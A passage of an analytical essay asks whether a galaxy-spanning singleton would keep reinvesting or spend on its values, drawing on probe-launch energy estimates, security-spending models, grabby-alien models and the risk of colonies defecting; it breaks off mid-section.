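By Armstrong and Sandberg's figures, launching all their fusion probes would use a tiny share of the solar system's resources. The launches would take six hours of sunlight, about one part in seven trillion of the Sun's output over the roughly five billion years it has left to shine. The probes would weigh less than a ten-billionth of Mercury, and the swarm would take less than 0.1% of the mass of the planets. Even if each self-replicating device had to weigh 500 tonnes, as in a cautious 1980 design, the launches would take 11,400 years of sunlight, or about two parts in a million of what remains.

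Armstrong and Sandberg consider their assumptions about dust and rocket efficiency the weakest part of the plan. If intergalactic space contained ten times as many large dust particles as they assume, it would be hard to get beyond the Local Group. Smaller errors could greatly increase the energy and material needed for the launches, though Armstrong and Sandberg think the project would remain feasible over cosmic timescales.

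If the launches take anywhere near this little energy, the Eudaimonians could start spending on their values almost immediately. Armstrong and Sandberg imagine a humanity that survives for a million years, settles a few star systems and uses nearly all its energy for its own amusement. The leftover energy could still power the launches many times over. In each new galaxy, the Eudaimonians could do the same on a smaller scale, sending probes to the surrounding stars and using the rest of their resources to create happy lives. Reinvestment would continue alongside this spending for billions of years, but would take only a small share of the resources.

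The Eudaimonians could also wait before they launched anything. Ord (2020) points out in *The precipice* that galaxies pass out of our reach every year, but the annual loss is only about one part in five billion of what we could reach. A delay of a million years would therefore lose about 0.02%. The singleton could gain much more than that if research during that time produced faster probes. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that probes with antimatter rockets could travel at 99% of the speed of light and reach 4.1 billion galaxies, more than five times as many as the fusion probes could reach at 80%.

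Sandberg gives a general condition for such delays. If probes have to travel a distance L, it pays to wait a time d for an improvement that raises their speed from v₁ to v₂ whenever

L × (1/v₁ − 1/v₂) > d.

On a journey of a billion light-years at close to the speed of light, a probe that travels one billionth faster arrives about a year sooner, so it is worth waiting up to a year to launch it. Sandberg concludes that even a species without competitors should first settle nearby systems and gather resources, so that it can send faster probes on the long journeys. Once dust and radiation prevented the probes from going any faster, the species would have little reason to gather more, so it could eventually spend the extra resources it had collected for speed.

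A singleton would lose more by sending slow probes than by starting late. At half the speed of light, probes that never stop can reach only about 116 million galaxies, because the rest recede too far before the probes arrive. But a singleton that is willing to wait can recover some of this loss by having its probes stop every billion years and accelerate again, using whatever they find there. According to Sandberg, a probe that does this at half the speed of light can eventually get about 7.5 billion light-years away instead of 4, which is almost as far as a probe launched at 80% of the speed of light can get without stopping. This plan would work poorly if there were Locusts, because they would already own many of the galaxies when the slow probes arrived.

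A singleton could also avoid most of the waste of a race, because it only has to send each galaxy enough probes to be confident that one survives. It could even aim for clusters or superclusters and spread out from there. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that this could reduce the launch energy by another factor of a hundred or a thousand.

A patient agent would therefore gain enormously from expanding, but an impatient one might still decline. The fusion plan uses about 28 millionths of a second of the Sun's output per galaxy. If a galaxy contains a hundred billion stars like the Sun, each with five billion years left to shine, it would return more than 10³² times the energy invested. Even an agent that valued all later returns at a hundredth of present ones would send the probes. But most people who discount the future do so by some percentage each year. At 1% a year, a return of this size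 no longer justifies the investment if it is more than about 7,500 years away, and a probe would take far longer than that to reach another galaxy. For a journey of a billion years to be worthwhile, the agent would have to discount by less than about one part in 13 million a year.

So an impatient singleton and a patient one would both spend resources on their values, but on very different scales. The impatient one might use the resources of the Sun and a few nearby stars and leave the rest of the universe unused, while the patient one might fill millions of galaxies with whatever it values. The patient one could start at home while the probes were still on their way.

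### Spending that looks like accumulation

An outsider might find it hard to tell that a singleton had stopped reinvesting, just as the bakery owner's neighbours couldn't tell from a delivery of timber whether she was building a storeroom or a music room. Suppose the people the Eudaimonians care about live as software, like Bostrom's uploads. To run these lives, the Eudaimonians would dismantle planets, surround stars with collectors and build enormous computers. A singleton preparing for another thousand years of growth would do the same.

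The outcome would depend on what the computers contained, which could take up very little space. A diamond made of two kinds of carbon atom could store one bit of data in each atom. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that one gram of it could hold all the data humanity had around 2011, along with the brain connections of everyone in Britain, at 100 terabytes per person. Nobody at another star could see whether a planet-sized computer was running billions of happy lives, designing better rockets or calculating pi.

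The same machine may also serve both purposes. One collector can power a happy life and a probe launch on the same day. If some of the people in the computers enjoy engineering, their work on the next probe might also serve both purposes.

A singleton that values happy lives has a reason to settle new stars for as long as they offer room for more such lives, so continued growth wouldn't prove that it was still putting off its spending. If it values computation, it might store its resources and wait for the universe to get colder, because it could then compute far more with them, according to Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*. Inactivity therefore wouldn't prove that it had given up its goals.

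An observer who could wait long enough might learn more from the last galaxies settled. The Eudaimonians would have nowhere left to send probes from there, so they would use everything they found for happy lives. An agent that cared only about expansion would use those galaxies only to try to get a little further.

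## Natural hazards and the price of security

A singleton that has settled every star it wants still has to protect them. According to premise 4, this takes only a small part of its resources once it has no rivals. Natural hazards are the easiest test of this premise because asteroids and volcanoes, unlike aliens or disloyal insiders, don't adapt to precautions, and there is a long record of past impacts and eruptions.

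### How dangerous nature is

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) ask how long an institution run by artificial general intelligence could last if nobody could match it economically or militarily. For the risk from natural disasters, they use Ord's estimate of about 1 in 10,000 this century, which covers both human extinction and a collapse without recovery. At that rate, a civilisation would last a million years on average.

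In a podcast interview, *#72* by Wiblin, Koehler and Harris (2020), Ord puts the risk for the next century at about 1 in 10,000 each for supervolcanoes and natural pandemics, one in a million for asteroids and comets, and one in a billion for exploding stars. These add up to about twice his total, but he means all of the figures only as orders of magnitude.

Our survival so far provides a check on estimates of natural extinction risk, and it covers hazards nobody has discovered yet. If the yearly chance of extinction is μ, the chance of lasting t years is e^(−μt). In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) apply this to the 200,000 years our species has existed. If μ were 1 in 14,000, we would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving this long, so they treat a rate that high as almost impossible. If μ were 1 in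 87,000, the chance would have been one in ten. The two million years of the genus *Homo* suggest a rate below 1 in 870,000 a year, or about 1 in 8,700 a century, which is close to Ord's estimate.

Only survivors can do this calculation, which biases the result. But if extinction rates were high, the few species that survived to do it would mostly have developed science early, and would find a short record behind them. In the simplest model that Snyder-Beattie and colleagues try, correcting for this bias less than doubles the bounds. The bias becomes severe only if science could hardly ever arise much sooner than it did.

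The record also comes from people who lived without electricity. A singleton made of machines could have weak points that they lacked, such as power grids that a solar storm can damage, and we can learn little about those from 200,000 years of hunting and gathering.

### Spare copies and spare energy

Finnveden and colleagues' main answer is redundancy. The institution would store copies, in many places, of everything it needs to rebuild itself, so that no local disaster could destroy them all. Suppose each of several distant settlements has an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of destruction per century, and the surviving settlements rebuild any that are destroyed. The chance of losing two particular settlements in the same century is then 1 in 100 million, and the chance of losing three is 1 in a trillion.

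As long as all the copies are on Earth, a global disaster could reach every one. Asteroid impacts and supervolcanic eruptions cause global damage mainly by sending dust and other particles too high for rain to wash out. The particles dim the sunlight for years, and crops fail. Machines don't need crops, so nuclear power or a few years of stored energy would keep them running. Pandemics wouldn't affect them. Finnveden and colleagues think that something like a computer virus could arise by accident, but that error correction would remove most of the copying mistakes it would need to evolve.

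These answers suit machines better than people. A democratic world republic of humans would have to store food for years or grow it without sunlight, and would still need doctors. It would have some natural redundancy, because people live in nearly every environment on Earth. The review *Extinction of the human species* notes that a disaster would have to reach all of them to kill everyone.

Preventing an asteroid or comet impact may be harder than surviving one. Astronomers think they have found all four asteroids wider than 10 kilometres that come near the Earth, and about 95% of the roughly 920 that measure between one and ten kilometres. None of those four will hit us in the next century. Comets of the same size are about as likely to hit us, but they are faster and harder to detect, and they can come straight from the outer solar system. According to Wiblin and colleagues, no known method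 of deflection would work on an object big enough to cause human extinction. Finnveden and colleagues expect future technology to do much better, but a singleton with good shelters wouldn't have to depend on that.

The ageing Sun is different because its effects are certain. In one to two billion years it will make the Earth uninhabitable for plants and animals, and in seven or eight billion it will swallow the planet. A singleton would have ample time to leave, and for survival alone it would need only a few other solar systems, close enough to exchange messages within a few years. But Finnveden and colleagues point out that an institution could ban new technology to keep its values from changing, and so never develop the means to leave the Earth.

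### What no precaution can prevent

Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge two limits to what security spending can achieve. It can't stop accessible energy from eventually running out, as the second law of thermodynamics requires. The institution also couldn't defend itself against an event that affected the whole universe. Their example is a Big Rip, in which the expansion of space tears everything apart, though they know of no such event in standard cosmology.

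Empty space may also be unstable. If so, a bubble of more stable space could form and grow at almost the speed of light, destroying whatever it met. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) argue in *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?* that such cosmic catastrophes happen at most about once in a billion years. At that maximum rate, a singleton planning a million years ahead would face a 0.1% risk over that period, while one planning ten billion years ahead would have about a one in 20,000 chance of surviving. The true rate may be far lower or even zero.

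Redundancy might help a little even here. A bubble can't travel faster than light, so once the expansion of the universe has cut groups of galaxies off from one another, a bubble that starts in one group can't reach the others. Redundancy wouldn't help against a Big Rip, which would destroy every group.

### How large a share would security take?

Security may take a lot of resources even when risks are low, because a very patient agent has a lot to lose and may go to great lengths to reduce those risks further. The following model is only an illustration, and its numbers aren't estimates.

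A singleton has a fixed income that it can't store. It puts a share s into security and spends the rest, 1 − s, on its final goals. Its hazard rate, meaning the chance of destruction per unit of time, is

h = f + e^(−ks).

The part of the hazard that protection can remove starts at 1 and falls exponentially at rate k as s rises. No amount of spending can lower the hazard below the floor f. Redundancy is one reason to expect an exponential fall, since each extra settlement multiplies the chance of losing everything by the same small fraction.

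At a constant hazard h, the singleton lasts 1/h on average. If it is perfectly patient and its value is linear in spending, it should therefore maximise

(1 − s) / h.

If the removable hazard starts at Ord's 1 in 10,000 a century, one unit of time is a million years.

| k | f | Best share for security | Average lifetime | Equivalent years of full spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 90% | 8.1 billion years | 810 million |
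| 10 | 0.01 | 58% | 76 million years | 32 million |
| 100 | 0.01 | 9% | 99 million years | 90 million |

With k at 10 and no floor, moving another 1% of income to security always lengthens the singleton's life by about 10%. When the singleton spends half its income on its goals, this shift cuts that spending by only 2%, so it is worthwhile. Once spending on goals has fallen to a tenth of income, the same shift cuts it by 10%, which cancels the gain. A singleton with no rivals that wants only happy lives therefore still spends 90% of its income on security.

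The floor changes this because protection eventually has little hazard left to remove. At a protection share of 58%, the removable hazard is down to 0.003, below the floor of 0.01. With k at 100, protection removes most of the removable hazard at a smaller share, so the singleton can stop at 9%.

Even if protection is effective, the best share of resources to spend on it can be large. Without a floor on risk, that share is 1 − 1/k, so raising k from 10 to 100 raises it from 90% to 99%. The singleton would then expect to last about 10⁴⁹ years, which is impossible if usable energy runs out long before that. A deadline lowers the best share, much as a floor does. If everything ends after a trillion years, the share falls from 99% to about 18%, because spending that much already makes the singleton almost sure to survive until then.

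Impatience has the same effect, because a discount rate adds to the hazard in the formula. Discounting by one part in 100 million a year changes the share as much as the floor of 0.01 does. At an ordinary 1% a year, the singleton would spend nothing on hazards this rare, with k at either 10 or 100. It would also spend nothing if protection hardly worked, which happens in this model when k is 1 or less. So a small security budget is good news only if it is small because protection works quickly and soon reaches its limit. A patient agent might also spend little because protection hardly works, which would leave it in danger.

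A small share of income probably does remove most of the natural hazard that can be removed. If a spare settlement takes 1% of income and cuts the removable hazard by a factor of 10,000, k is about 920, and with a floor of 0.01 the best share to spend is about 1.2%. For a singleton that owns many stars, one more settlement would take far less than 1%. It may not even count as a security expense, because people can live happily there even if no disaster comes.

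### Economic models of safety spending

Economists who study safety spending mostly write about dangers that people create themselves. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, set natural risk aside and consider a planner whose technology keeps improving. People could consume everything the technology produces, but the planner can hold some of it back, by banning risky production or by paying for things like pandemic detection. The hazard rate is

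δ = c × A^α × x^β,

where A is the level of technology, x is the share that people consume and c is a constant. Better technology makes the world more dangerous, and restraint makes it safer.

In the simulation, α is 1, β is 2, technology grows by 2% a year and the hazard today is about 0.1% a year. At first the planner gives up no consumption for safety, because people are fairly poor and value extra consumption highly. The hazard peaks about 25 years from now, when the planner begins to give up consumption for safety. In the long run the share that people consume shrinks by 1.2% a year, so the share given up for safety approaches 100%. Consumption still grows by 0.8% a year, because technology grows faster than the share shrinks. The simulated civilisation has about a 65% chance of never suffering a man-made catastrophe.

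This good outcome depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Trammell and Aschenbrenner measure with γ. Long-term survival is possible only if γ is above 1. People who are rich enough then gain so little from consuming more that they prefer safety, a shift that *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) calls a "pivot to safety". An agent with linear value has a γ of 0, so growing richer does not make it more cautious in this way. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) draws the same contrast in a model of AI development that gives every unit of services equal weight.

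With γ at 0, a discount rate of 2% and the other figures unchanged, Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas give a hazard that settles at 1% a year. Civilisation would then last about another century on average. If the discount rate falls below 1%, their condition for a best plan to exist no longer holds. Koopmans's paradox of the postponed splurge then applies again, because with growth, an agent keeps gaining by waiting.

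### When growth has stopped

Only part of this carries over to a singleton that has finished growing. Its technology no longer gets more dangerous, so nothing keeps pushing the share towards 100%. But its hazard doesn't keep falling either. Because any constant hazard eventually makes a catastrophe certain, as Trammell and Aschenbrenner stress, the singleton can only choose how long it expects to last.

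A rough calculation from their hazard formula shows what that might involve. Suppose a patient singleton with linear value stopped at today's technology and faced a natural hazard of 1 in 870,000 a year, plus a man-made hazard of 0.1% a year if it consumed all it could. It would do best to cut the man-made hazard until it equalled the natural one, which would mean giving up about 97% of its possible consumption. If it also reduced the natural hazard, it would give up even more for safety overall, because it would have a longer future to protect. This is true even though protection against asteroids can itself take few resources.

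The 97% depends heavily on the formula. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, also consider a hazard that rises only with the logarithm of consumption. An agent that halved its consumption from 1,000 units would then lower the hazard by only a tenth, which is hardly worth the sacrifice. Today's man-made hazard may also be a poor guide to a singleton's. A commenter on the forum post *Existential Risk and Economic Growth* objected to an early version of the model, arguing that societies, however rich, fund wars and dangerous technology because they fear their competitors. A singleton has no competitors to fear, and it could dismantle weapons that rivals would have to keep.

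Stopping also eliminates one kind of danger. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, a paper about AI companies, distinguishes the hazard of operating what already exists from the hazard of taking the next step, and a pause ends only the second. If all the risk came from taking steps, a singleton would be safest if it never invented anything again. But if it already owns something dangerous, it may need more research to make that safe. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of technological growth is typically above zero. So a singleton could stop accumulating stars and still have a good reason to continue its research.

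The model in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) fits a singleton without growth more easily. As in the illustration above, the risk falls exponentially towards a floor as spending rises. The main difference is that the danger comes only once. Jones says that the framework could also be applied to asteroids. In the baseline case, there is a 1% chance of extinction in ten years' time. Spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of this risk, and no amount of spending could remove more than half. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year until the danger has passed, even if nobody cares about future generations. The share is so high because, by the values that US agencies use, Americans' remaining lives are worth about 180 years of consumption to them.

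Jones also finds that the best share is largest when protection is moderately effective. It falls to 7.2% if a year's output removes only a fifth of the removable risk, and to 12.5% if it removes four fifths. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best share averages 8.1%. It is zero in a third of them, generally because the risk is tiny or spending does little to reduce it.

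These figures rise quickly if the singleton cares about the future. Counting one future generation as large as the present one nearly doubles the baseline share, to 29.5%. A patient singleton with linear value and a million good years ahead would put its entire income into security for the whole decade. It would then be done with that spending, which would have taken up one part in 100,000 of its time.

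Much of the protection against nature might follow this pattern. Gan treats safety knowledge as a stock that goes on protecting people after they acquire it, whereas the illustration with k and f assumes that the singleton must spend resources on all its protection again every year. A singleton has to learn only once how to track comets or live without sunlight. After that, it would spend resources on upkeep, such as replacing worn-out telescopes and rebuilding the occasional lost settlement.

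## Alien civilisations that have not been seen

Unlike an asteroid, an alien civilisation could respond to a singleton's defences, and it might also take galaxies that the singleton hoped to settle. By Bostrom's definition, a government with such a neighbour within reach is not a singleton, although it may believe that it is one.

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman treat aliens as the main exception to their case that an institution run by artificial general intelligence could last for a very long time. In Assadi's paper, Finnveden remarks that competition returns whenever civilisations meet. This implies that one peaceful meeting wouldn't rule out later competition, because the singleton could meet another civilisation a billion years later. Even if no rival exists, a singleton that thinks one is likely enough has a reason to go on reinvesting.

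### Whether anyone is there

*If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (Hanson, Martin and colleagues, 2021) is the best-known attempt to estimate how far away such rivals are. The paper defines a civilisation as "grabby" if it expands steadily in every direction, visibly changes the regions it controls, and lasts until another grabby civilisation displaces it. In its model, all grabby civilisations expand at the same speed, and no new one can arise in space that another already holds.

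The model assumes that evolution has to pass several "hard steps" before a civilisation can appear. Each would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. If there are n hard steps, a planet's chance of completing them all within a time T is proportional to Tⁿ. With six, a planet that stays habitable twice as long has 64 times the chance. On planets that succeed, the steps and the remaining habitable time all have the same average length, so Earth's history can be used to make a rough estimate of n. Life appeared here about 0.4 billion years after the planet became habitable, which suggests about twelve steps. Complex life has about 1.1 billion years left, which suggests about four. Hanson and colleagues use six as a cautious middle estimate.

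Our civilisation seems to have appeared surprisingly early. Most stars last longer than the Sun, some of them about two thousand times longer. If their planets can support life, nearly all civilisations should appear much later than ours. Hanson and colleagues explain our early arrival by proposing that grabby civilisations will soon fill the universe, so any civilisation that still finds empty space around it must have appeared before that happens.

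Hanson and colleagues infer that grabby civilisations expand at more than half the speed of light, because we see no alien regions in the sky. A civilisation expanding at nearly the speed of light arrives soon after its light does, so few observers would see it before it reached them. Slower expansion would be visible from almost everywhere. They also assume that our date is a typical one for a grabby civilisation to start. On these assumptions, grabby civilisations already control 40–50% of the universe, and each will end up with between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies. If our descendants expand too, they will meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years. A rough calculation from the density of galaxies in the model gives each territory a radius of between 230 million and 1.5 billion light-years, so neighbouring home worlds would be roughly half a billion to three billion light-years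 apart.

A much simpler explanation for an empty sky is that life may be so rare, and the universe so large, that nobody is within reach. This explanation requires either that we are early by luck or that we are not early at all. If no planet stays habitable for more than ten billion years, our date falls roughly within the earliest tenth even with six hard steps, which is only mildly surprising. Hanson and colleagues reply that excluding planets around small, long-lived stars assumes that life must take a path much like Earth's. It might also begin on ocean worlds, where many of the supposed obstacles hardly matter. The model's distances also depend on how much anyone can infer from their own position in history, which is disputed.

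Forethought takes a position between these views. It estimates that if all life on Earth died out, aliens would have around a 50% chance of eventually settling our part of the universe. A singleton that stayed at home would presumably face about the same chance of aliens arriving. They would probably come from far away, because fast expanders that started nearby long ago would be here already. For the same reason, a civilisation that began expanding a billion years before us is probably more than a billion light-years away. Similar reasoning suggests that the nearest aliens are more than 100 million light-years from Earth.

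Civilisations that never expand could be closer than grabby ones, but the model gives little reason to expect any nearby. With six hard steps, we should expect even one to have ever existed in our galaxy only if there are more than 10,000 of them for every grabby civilisation. We should expect one to be active here now only if that ratio exceeds ten million, assuming each lasts a million years.

### Why an empty sky proves little

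Olson (2014), in *Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations*, treats expanding civilisations like bubbles in boiling water, which start at random places and grow until they fill the pot. The share of space that is still empty at time t is

g(t) = exp(−∫ f(t′) V(t′, t) dt′),

where f is the rate at which expanding civilisations appear and V is the volume that one starting at time t′ would have reached by time t. The integral is the average number of fronts that would have passed a random point by then. If that number is two, about 14% of space is still empty. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture*, a 2026 paper of that name, applies the same mathematics to separate galaxies and leaves out complications such as competing strategies.

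Olson adds a delay between the arrival of the first probes and any change that a distant observer could see. In his default scenario, probes travel at half the speed of light, the delay is 100 million years, and one expanding civilisation appears per billion years in every 100 cubes of space a billion light-years on a side. About 88% of the universe is full today, and alien activity is visible from practically everywhere. We see no such activity, which counts against that scenario. In another scenario, probes travel at 94% of the speed of light, the delay is 800 million years, and civilisations appear half as often. The universe is then 98.8% full, but signs of this are visible from only 2.5% of the remaining places.

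The search for alien engineering can rule out slow, conspicuous neighbours more easily than fast ones. A follow-up paper, *Estimates for the number of visible galaxy-spanning civilizations and the cosmological expansion* (2015), finds that the models are consistent with expanding civilisations we can't observe and also with there being none. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) considers machines that spread without ever becoming conspicuous. The lack of sightings suggests that civilisations using whole galaxies are rare or absent, but it doesn't rule out such machines.

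The fast expanders are also the ones a singleton is most likely to meet. In Olson's model, the space a type of civilisation fills depends on how often it appears times the cube of its expansion speed. A type that expands ten times as fast can be a thousand times rarer and still fill as much space. Most aliens don't have to want territory for expansion to occur. Olson (2016) points out in *Long-term implications of observing an expanding cosmological civilization* that even a species of monks could carelessly build a superintelligence that expands without them.

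### How much warning a singleton would get

Suppose a civilisation starts to expand at a distance of D light-years, its front moves at a fraction v of the speed of light, and its activity is visible from the start. The time between the arrival of its first light and the arrival of its first probes is

W = D × (1/v − 1) years.

| Speed of the front | Warning from 100 million light-years | Warning from 1 billion light-years |
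|---|---|---|
| 50% of light speed | 100 million years | 1 billion years |
| 80% | 25 million years | 250 million years |
| 99% | 1 million years | 10 million years |
| 99.9% | 100,000 years | 1 million years |

If an alien civilisation expands towards us at 99% of the speed of light, its front has already covered 99% of the distance by the time its first light reaches us. A front that appears to be a billion light-years away would really be 10 million light-years away. These figures ignore the expansion of the universe, which makes little difference at such distances.

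Ten million years is still a long time to prepare. Armstrong and Sandberg's machines needed 31 years to turn Mercury into a swarm of solar collectors. The Milky Way is about 100,000 light-years across, so a million years would be enough to send orders to every star in it and receive the results. If the singleton keeps enough matter and energy unused, it doesn't have to build weapons in advance. It needs good telescopes and a store of knowledge, which take few resources by its standards. If it stopped its research early, it could probably catch up in ten million years, provided that technology has a ceiling and that civilisations reach it quickly, as Olson assumes.

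The singleton could use some of this reserve in the meantime. A computer that runs happy lives could switch to designing defences if a rival appeared, but matter fed into black holes for energy can't be recovered. A possible rival is therefore a reason to prefer reversible spending, but doesn't by itself require the singleton to put off all spending.

The calculation fails if the aliens are hard to see. If distant observers can detect them only after a delay of T years, the warning time shrinks to W − T. With a delay of 100 million years, probes from a billion light-years away at 99% of the speed of light would arrive 90 million years before the first light from any visible change, so the singleton would learn of its rival only when the probes reached its territory.

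Outposts can warn the singleton of a front that nobody can see from a distance, because they can detect the probes that reach them and send a message home. The formula for W then applies with the outpost's distance in place of D. Outposts 100 million light-years out would give the home galaxy a million years' warning of such a front moving at 99% of the speed of light. This assumes that the outposts survive long enough to send a message. Outposts give no earlier warning of a visible front. One between the singleton's home and the aliens receives the aliens' light first, but its message home can't overtake that light.

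### What a late start would lose

A singleton that arms in time can still lose nearly all the territory it might have settled. Olson calculates how much territory remains for a civilisation that starts to expand only when it sees another one expanding. He assumes that both expand at the same speed, that whoever reaches a galaxy first keeps it, and that they don't fight.

If the aliens start a billion light-years away and both sides travel at half the speed of light, his formula leaves the latecomer about 28% of the volume it could have reached without them. At 99% of the speed of light it keeps about half of one percent. When the two start much closer together than the distance they can eventually travel, the latecomer's share is roughly

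(1 − v) / 2.

When both sides have faster probes, the latecomer can reach more of the universe but gets a smaller share of it. The volume it gets is largest when both can travel at about 75% of the speed of light. Above that speed, the loss of share outweighs the gain in reach. Olson finds that this volume differs by only about a factor of two between seeing the aliens just outside our own supercluster and seeing them eight billion light-years away. If two alien civilisations are visible in different parts of the sky and can travel fast enough, the latecomer may run into a border with one of them in every direction.

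No reserve at home can make up for this, because the singleton loses the territory while it is still unaware of the aliens. It can only launch earlier. If it starts S years before the aliens' first light arrives, the same geometry gives it a share of about

(1 − v × (1 − S/D)) / 2.

If a singleton and aliens a billion light-years away expand towards each other at 99% of the speed of light, a singleton that waits until it can see the aliens' expansion begin gets 0.5% of the distance between them. Starting ten million years before that point raises its share to about 1%, and starting half a billion years before raises it to about 25%. If it starts at the same time as the aliens, it gets half.

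A patient singleton that thinks aliens are at all likely should therefore settle early. Armstrong and Sandberg estimate that the launches might take only six hours of the Sun's energy output, so settling early needn't delay its spending at home. Unlike a singleton without rivals, it can't safely wait a few hundred million years for better probes, cross the universe slowly, or aim for just a few galaxies and fill in the rest later.

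A disadvantage of settling early is that the singleton meets the aliens sooner. If both expand at the same speed, they meet halfway, in about half the time the aliens would have needed to reach a singleton that stayed at home. But the meeting then happens hundreds of millions of light-years from the home galaxy. Whether that distance protects anything depends on how hard it is to capture a settled galaxy.

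### Whether defence has the advantage in space

Hanson and colleagues leave open whether grabby civilisations fight or keep a peaceful border when they meet. Olson assumes that no civilisation takes space that another already occupies, because all the civilisations he considers have reached the same level of technology. If he is right, the singleton only has to worry about others reaching unoccupied space first.

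The main reason to think defenders would have the advantage is distance. Everything an attacker uses has to cross millions of light-years and slow down at the end, while the defender can draw on whole stars. Someone who reaches a galaxy first could therefore set aside a small part of it for defence and hold out against anyone who doesn't send vastly more. One participant in an online debate about competition in space thinks there is about an 80% chance that defence has the advantage.

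The same debate produced several reasons for doubt. The most efficient structures may be the easiest to hit. A swarm of collectors around a star, or a computer as large as a planet, can't dodge a projectile that arrives at nearly the speed of light. If the singleton has to build smaller or better-armoured structures instead, everything it does becomes less efficient, so security takes far more resources than the weapons alone. An attacker that only wanted to destroy the singleton might also be able to make stars explode or collapse.

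Forethought notes that castles and later trenches gave defenders the advantage until new weapons ended it. It thinks the advantage might last if technology stops improving. But nobody has seen a war between stars or knows what weapons would exist at the limits of technology. An estimate of 80% is high for so little evidence, and it still leaves a one in five chance that the singleton could lose what it holds.

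A simple contest gives an idea of how much defence matters for spending. The numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that an attacker brings forces equal to everything the singleton owns. The singleton has kept a share s in reserve, and one unit of defence is worth d units of attack. Its chance of holding out is

d × s / (d × s + 1).

It gets value only from the remaining share, 1 − s, and only if it survives.

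| Probability of attack | Defender's advantage d | Best reserve | Chance of holding out if attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain | 1 | 41% | 29% |
| Certain | 100 | 9% | 90% |
| 50% | 1 | None | 0% |
| 50% | 100 | 6% | 86% |
| 1% | 100 | Almost none | Under 1% |

A singleton with a large advantage over an attacker can be fairly safe and still spend more than 90% of what it owns. Without that advantage, it keeps a large reserve only if it thinks an attack is very likely. If an attack is only as likely as not, it does better to spend everything and hope that nobody comes. This model of the contest leaves out whatever the singleton enjoys before the attack, which is another reason to hold less. But an attacker a hundred times richer would cancel a hundredfold advantage, so a singleton that expects a richer neighbour has a reason to keep growing as well as keep a reserve. The reserve needed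 against comets, by contrast, doesn't depend on how much anyone else owns.

Some weapons would make any reserve useless. The worst might be a deliberately triggered bubble of more stable space, which Hanson and colleagues mention a civilisation might set off soon after it appears. The participant who favours defence thinks it about 40% likely that anyone could trigger one, but counts this danger separately because it wins nobody any territory. For a singleton, it is like the part of the natural hazard that no protection can remove, and so is a reason to spend sooner.

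The two sides might also negotiate. Olson suggests that a superintelligence with a simple goal could be predictable enough for game theory to apply. Assadi describes how rational opponents can avoid a war if they agree on each side's chance of winning and divide the stakes in proportion. A side with a 60% chance of victory would get about 60% of what they dispute. But it might then use its larger share to demand more, so the agreement holds only if both sides can bind themselves to it. Because the stronger side gets more, a singleton that expects to bargain has much the same reason to accumulate resources as one that expects to fight.

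### Beliefs that would keep a singleton accumulating

A singleton that is convinced it is alone can spend little on guarding against aliens. It would keep some telescopes running and otherwise spend as if premise 2 were true. The same is true of a singleton that expects aliens but cares only about the next million years, or only about a palace on Earth. It does not value the galaxies it would lose to aliens, and an attack is probably too far off to matter.

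If a patient singleton expects aliens and believes that defence has a large advantage, it should settle as much as it can as early as it can. It would keep a modest reserve in each galaxy and use the rest for happy lives or whatever else it values. It would behave like Shulman's Eudaimonians racing the Locusts, though it might never learn whether it had rivals. Competitive pressure would fall mainly on the frontier, as in Hanson's model of colonisation, and most of the territory would soon lie far behind the frontier.

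A singleton would accumulate resources heavily only if several conditions held at once. It must think that it is likely to meet a neighbour, and that the neighbour may be about as strong as itself or stronger. It must also think that defence has little advantage over attack, but that extra strength would still make a real difference to a war or a negotiation. It must care almost as much about the distant future as about the present, and value resources almost in proportion to their quantity. Most of what it enjoys must also be hard to convert into defences at short notice. If it believed that one weapon could destroy everything whatever it did, accumulating would be pointless.

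A singleton could reasonably think each of these beliefs has a fair chance of being true, particularly if it thinks that fast or quiet aliens would be invisible until they arrived. But the beliefs justify growth only until every galaxy within reach has an owner or has receded too far, because after that the singleton could gather more only by war. The reserve could remain necessary for much longer, until the expansion of the universe separates the last neighbours, which takes about 150 billion years for galaxy groups like ours. Stars like the Sun burn out long before then, so the singleton would have to keep its reserve in small, slow-burning stars or as unburnt gas.

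## Defection inside the singleton

A singleton with no neighbours could still create rivals. When it settles other galaxies, it gives distant colonies control of whole stars, and any colony might stop obeying. Premise 2 of the argument would then be false, even if it was true when the singleton formed.

### How a rival could arise

Distance makes a revolt hard to stop. A message to Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, takes about 2.5 million years, and a reply takes as long. Forethought's *A nightwatchman on every probe* (2026) describes someone conquering an inhabited galaxy. The galaxy's neighbours might need millions of years to learn of the attack and prepare a response, and each would rather strengthen its own defences than punish the attacker. Soldiers stationed there might not help. A reader commenting on Hanson's essay *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict* imagines a governor and garrison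 only 25 light-years from home. They can never expect to leave, and new supplies take generations to arrive, so they have little reason to follow orders from the capital.

Copies of the same agent could also come to hold different values. *AGI and Lock-in* notes that human values change with hunger, age, social pressure and new arguments. A machine could be free of hunger and age, but it would still have to learn about the places it settles. If its goal is to create happy lives, for example, what it learns about minds might change what it counts as a happy life. Two colonies that began with the same goal might then disagree about how to use the same star.

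Officials or subsystems could also seize power at the centre. *AGI and Lock-in* distinguishes revolts that a state's essential supporters, such as its army, start or allow from revolts that succeed despite their opposition. Unlike a breakaway colony, a complete coup would leave the new ruler with no rivals, so it could spend freely on its own goals. Premise 5 would fail for the old ruler, but there would still be a singleton.

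### A billion chances to fail

If N colonies each have an independent chance p of ever defecting, the chance that at least one does is

1 − (1 − p)^N.

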